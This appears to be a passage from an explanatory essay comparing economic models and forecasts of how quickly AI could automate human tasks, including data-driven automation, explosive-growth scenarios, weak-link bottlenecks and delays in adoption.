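In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve through research. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) assumes instead that they improve through data, which people and machines produce whenever they do a task, so workers help train the machines that replace them. If the bookkeeper's calls to suppliers are recorded, for example, software can learn from the recordings to make the calls itself.

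Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on σ and on η, which measures how strongly additional data raises a machine's productivity. If σ × η is at most one, automation is complete in the limit. If it is more than one, automation may stop partway, with machines concentrating on tasks that already have plenty of data, which produces still more data about those tasks, and people keeping the rest. With σ at 0.3, η would have to exceed 3.3 for automation to stop partway. Whatever the values of σ and η, automation is also complete in the limit if data about any task helps machines with similar tasks and a chain of such links connects the whole economy.

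Even when the share of tasks that people do falls toward zero, the last part of automation is very slow. Farboodi and colleagues prove that, with a fixed stock of machines, this share shrinks as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. In the invented example below, the human share after t years is 10/(10 + t) in the right-hand column, while in the middle column it halves every ten years.

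| Share of tasks that people do | Steady halving | Power of time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| 25% | Year 20 | Year 30 |
| 12.5% | Year 30 | Year 70 |
| 6.25% | Year 40 | Year 150 |
| 0.8% | Year 70 | Year 1,270 |

Someone who watched only the first ten years couldn't tell the two paths apart. In this model, people keep the last tasks even though machines can do them, because computing power earns more elsewhere. Noah Smith's argument about well-paid bookkeepers works the same way.

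The slow ending depends on the stock of machines being fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy save and build more machines, growth explodes in finite time, while wages eventually stagnate. The power law therefore reflects a shortage of computers and robots, and would matter less in an economy that spent heavily on both. AI companies are also trying to avoid waiting for data from ordinary work. Farboodi and colleagues describe simulated offices, with an email inbox and a chat account, where an AI can practise a white-collar job.

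### The case for a short gap

Electric motors paid off only after owners had rebuilt their factories around them. Firms would have to change much less to use an AI that could do everything a remote worker does, because it could use the same email, files and accounting program. It could also do much of the integration itself. The plumbing firm took months to move its records because its staff had other work, but an AI could read ten years of invoices in an afternoon and ask the owner about the odd ones.

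The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued along these lines in a December 2025 essay. If AI models were really like people on a server, Patel wrote, firms would take them on faster than they hire people. A new AI worker could read the company's messages and documents within minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Firms would also avoid the risk of a bad hire, because copies of a good AI are all equally good. On this view, adoption is slow mostly because the models still lack abilities a worker needs.

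The argument is persuasive for an AI that can do a whole job, which is a much higher bar than doing most of the job's tasks. It is weaker where a person must be accountable for the tax forms or where a state requires a licensed person. A small firm's owner might also take years to trust an AI with the bank account, however quickly it could learn the business.

AI might also speed up its own improvement, which would bring the feasibility date closer. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research fields in which progress in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5 percent of work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. In their model, bottlenecks don't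 prevent this as long as automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Anton Korinek, an economist and co-author of the paper, has warned that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, according to Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*.

An earlier paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can handle more complex ones every year. If the complexity of human work has a limit, machines reach it after 20 years in one scenario and 5 in a more aggressive one, and wages collapse. If the supply of ever more complex tasks is large enough, people always have work and wages may rise forever. The two outcomes can look alike for years because both begin with machines taking over simple tasks.

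In GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, investors spend money on computing power. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Running this AI on chips raises output, and investors put part of that output into more chips. Investment rises gradually because building faster costs more. Growth can become explosive once AI does most tasks.

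In GATE, progress on every task depends on computing power. That assumption fits programming much better than rewiring a building, where a robot's hands matter too. The model is more useful for showing how fast automation could go if computing were the main limit than for showing that computing is the main limit.

Patel has since become much more optimistic about AI's abilities. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

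Combined with the argument about adoption, this would leave very little time between AI that does most tasks and AI that has taken over most office jobs. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI, because a computer can check a proof and the work doesn't require waiting for other people. METR's time horizons are also based on tasks with checkable answers. Fast progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI can become expert quickly when it gets clear feedback, but weaker evidence about jobs where feedback is slow or vague.

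### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will unfold over decades. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate advances in AI methods, the products built with them, the decision to use those products, and the slower change in how organisations work. New methods can arrive every few months, but each later stage depends on people and goes slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A driverless car company, for example, can't learn everything in simulation, so it has to increase passenger numbers gradually and collect evidence that the cars are safe.

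Jones and Tonetti assume that firms switch to a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper, so all of the delay in their model comes before automation is feasible. Narayanan and Kapoor put much of the delay after that point, and they also expect people to spend more of their time supervising AI. If both are right, the delays add up. If AI becomes able to handle its own integration into firms, the delay from reorganising them could shrink, but the time needed to prove that a machine is safe might not.

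Firms also have a reason to keep people after a machine has taken over their tasks. When tasks are weak links, a failure lowers output far more than a success raises it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports Jones and Tonetti's figures for tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, while making them a tenth as productive cuts output by 68 percent before the economy can adjust. These numbers match a σ of 0.2. At 0.3, the loss would be about 39 percent.

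In November 2026, an automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed at the airline Delta, delaying more than 1,000 flights while crews worked around it by hand. A plumbing firm has less at stake, but it might still want somebody who could run the payroll if the software failed. But Neely points out that people lose the skill when the machine works well. Human backups therefore work best in the first years after a firm automates.

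In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they still expect growth of perhaps 4 to 5 percent a year over the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They argue that growth would reach double digits only if automation were fast across the whole economy, AI caused an explosion in research, firms invested and found buyers for what they make, and AI-driven cyberattacks did little damage.

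People would also have to keep spending heavily on what machines make. If food and software became almost free, people might spend their money on nurses, restaurants and live music. Human work would then make up most of GDP even if machines did nearly everything that people do today, and growth would depend on how fast nurses and waiters became more productive.

This is a good argument against explosive growth, but it doesn't show that jobs like bookkeeping are safe. In its baseline scenario, the economy would roughly double in 15 years, and a change that large could easily eliminate many office occupations.

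Erdil, who led the work on GATE, expects slower progress than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, later than Patel's. Their disagreement shows that a growth model settles little by itself, because its result depends on the numbers people put into it.

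### Why the forecasts differ

**How easily one task replaces another.** Jones and Tonetti defend their low elasticity between tasks with studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of these studies finds an average of 0.3, and others find between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these numbers, since firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. Computers are also evidence of a low elasticity. The number of transistors on a chip has grown 50-million-fold since the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. This happens when extra computing is of little use without more of everything else.

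Both pieces of evidence concern a world in which the list of necessary tasks changes slowly. A firm can also redesign its work so that it no longer needs a task. If every supplier sent its bills electronically, neither the plumbing firm's bookkeeper nor a machine would have to ask plumbers for receipts. Mobile banking similarly made visits to the branch unnecessary. Over decades, changes like these would make the economy less dependent on its scarcest tasks than the estimates suggest, though nobody has measured by how much.

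The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. He expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks software is now general enough that progress on robots depends mainly on ordinary hardware engineering. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to their different views on robots.

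Given how unreliable robots still are outside factories, the end of the decade looks early. But he is right about how much depends on them. Without capable robots, AI can do only the third of the economy that consists of cognitive work, for a gain of between 20% and 100%, and then growth depends on people again. Capable robots may remove that limit.

Korinek and Jones, who hold quite different views about explosive growth, have now built a model together at Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets σ at 0.5. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops in 2030. It describes three scenarios but doesn't give any of them a probability.

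| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI does | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The task shares come from Brown (2026), *How AI might reshape the economy*. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher because workers such as electricians and nurses have become the scarce input. Weak links can therefore allow a few years of very fast growth, with high unemployment and lower pay for office workers, but they make that growth hard to sustain once AI has taken over most cognitive work.

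In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. The extreme scenario would probably require both AI that improves itself and unusually fast adoption.

In all three scenarios, AI's effect on research adds less than 1 percent to workers' productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work such as experiments. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Several of the economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic also sells this technology, though the scenarios don't present it very favorably.

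**Whether the past rate of automation still applies.** Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a solution is worth the most. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so AI can't speed up its own improvement in particular. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as companies build chips. Jones and Tonetti would probably reply that a digital worker is a machine that is good at many tasks, which their model already allows. But no machine in the history they use became good at so many tasks at once, so their simulations don't allow for one.

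The past rate of 1.7 percent a year also reflects slow adoption, not just slow improvement in machines, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to count what firms had automated. Firms in their model switch immediately, so the model attributes all of the slowness to a lack of good machines. If AI shortens the time firms take to adopt, the past rate is too low a forecast even if the technology improves no faster than before.

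At 1.7 percent a year, the share of tasks that people do would take about 41 years to fall by half, from 19 percent in 2023 to 9.5 percent, and would not reach 1 percent until the 2190s. Jones and Tonetti's simulation gets there sooner because its rate rises over time. To reach 1 percent by Erdil's median date of 2040, machines would have to take over about 16 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, more than nine times the historical rate. Patel and Erdil disagree by about a decade, but both expect a sharp break with the past seventy years. If Erdil's date is when machines could do all the work, rather than when firms already use them to do it, firms would still need time after that date to reorganise, and regulators would need time to give approval.
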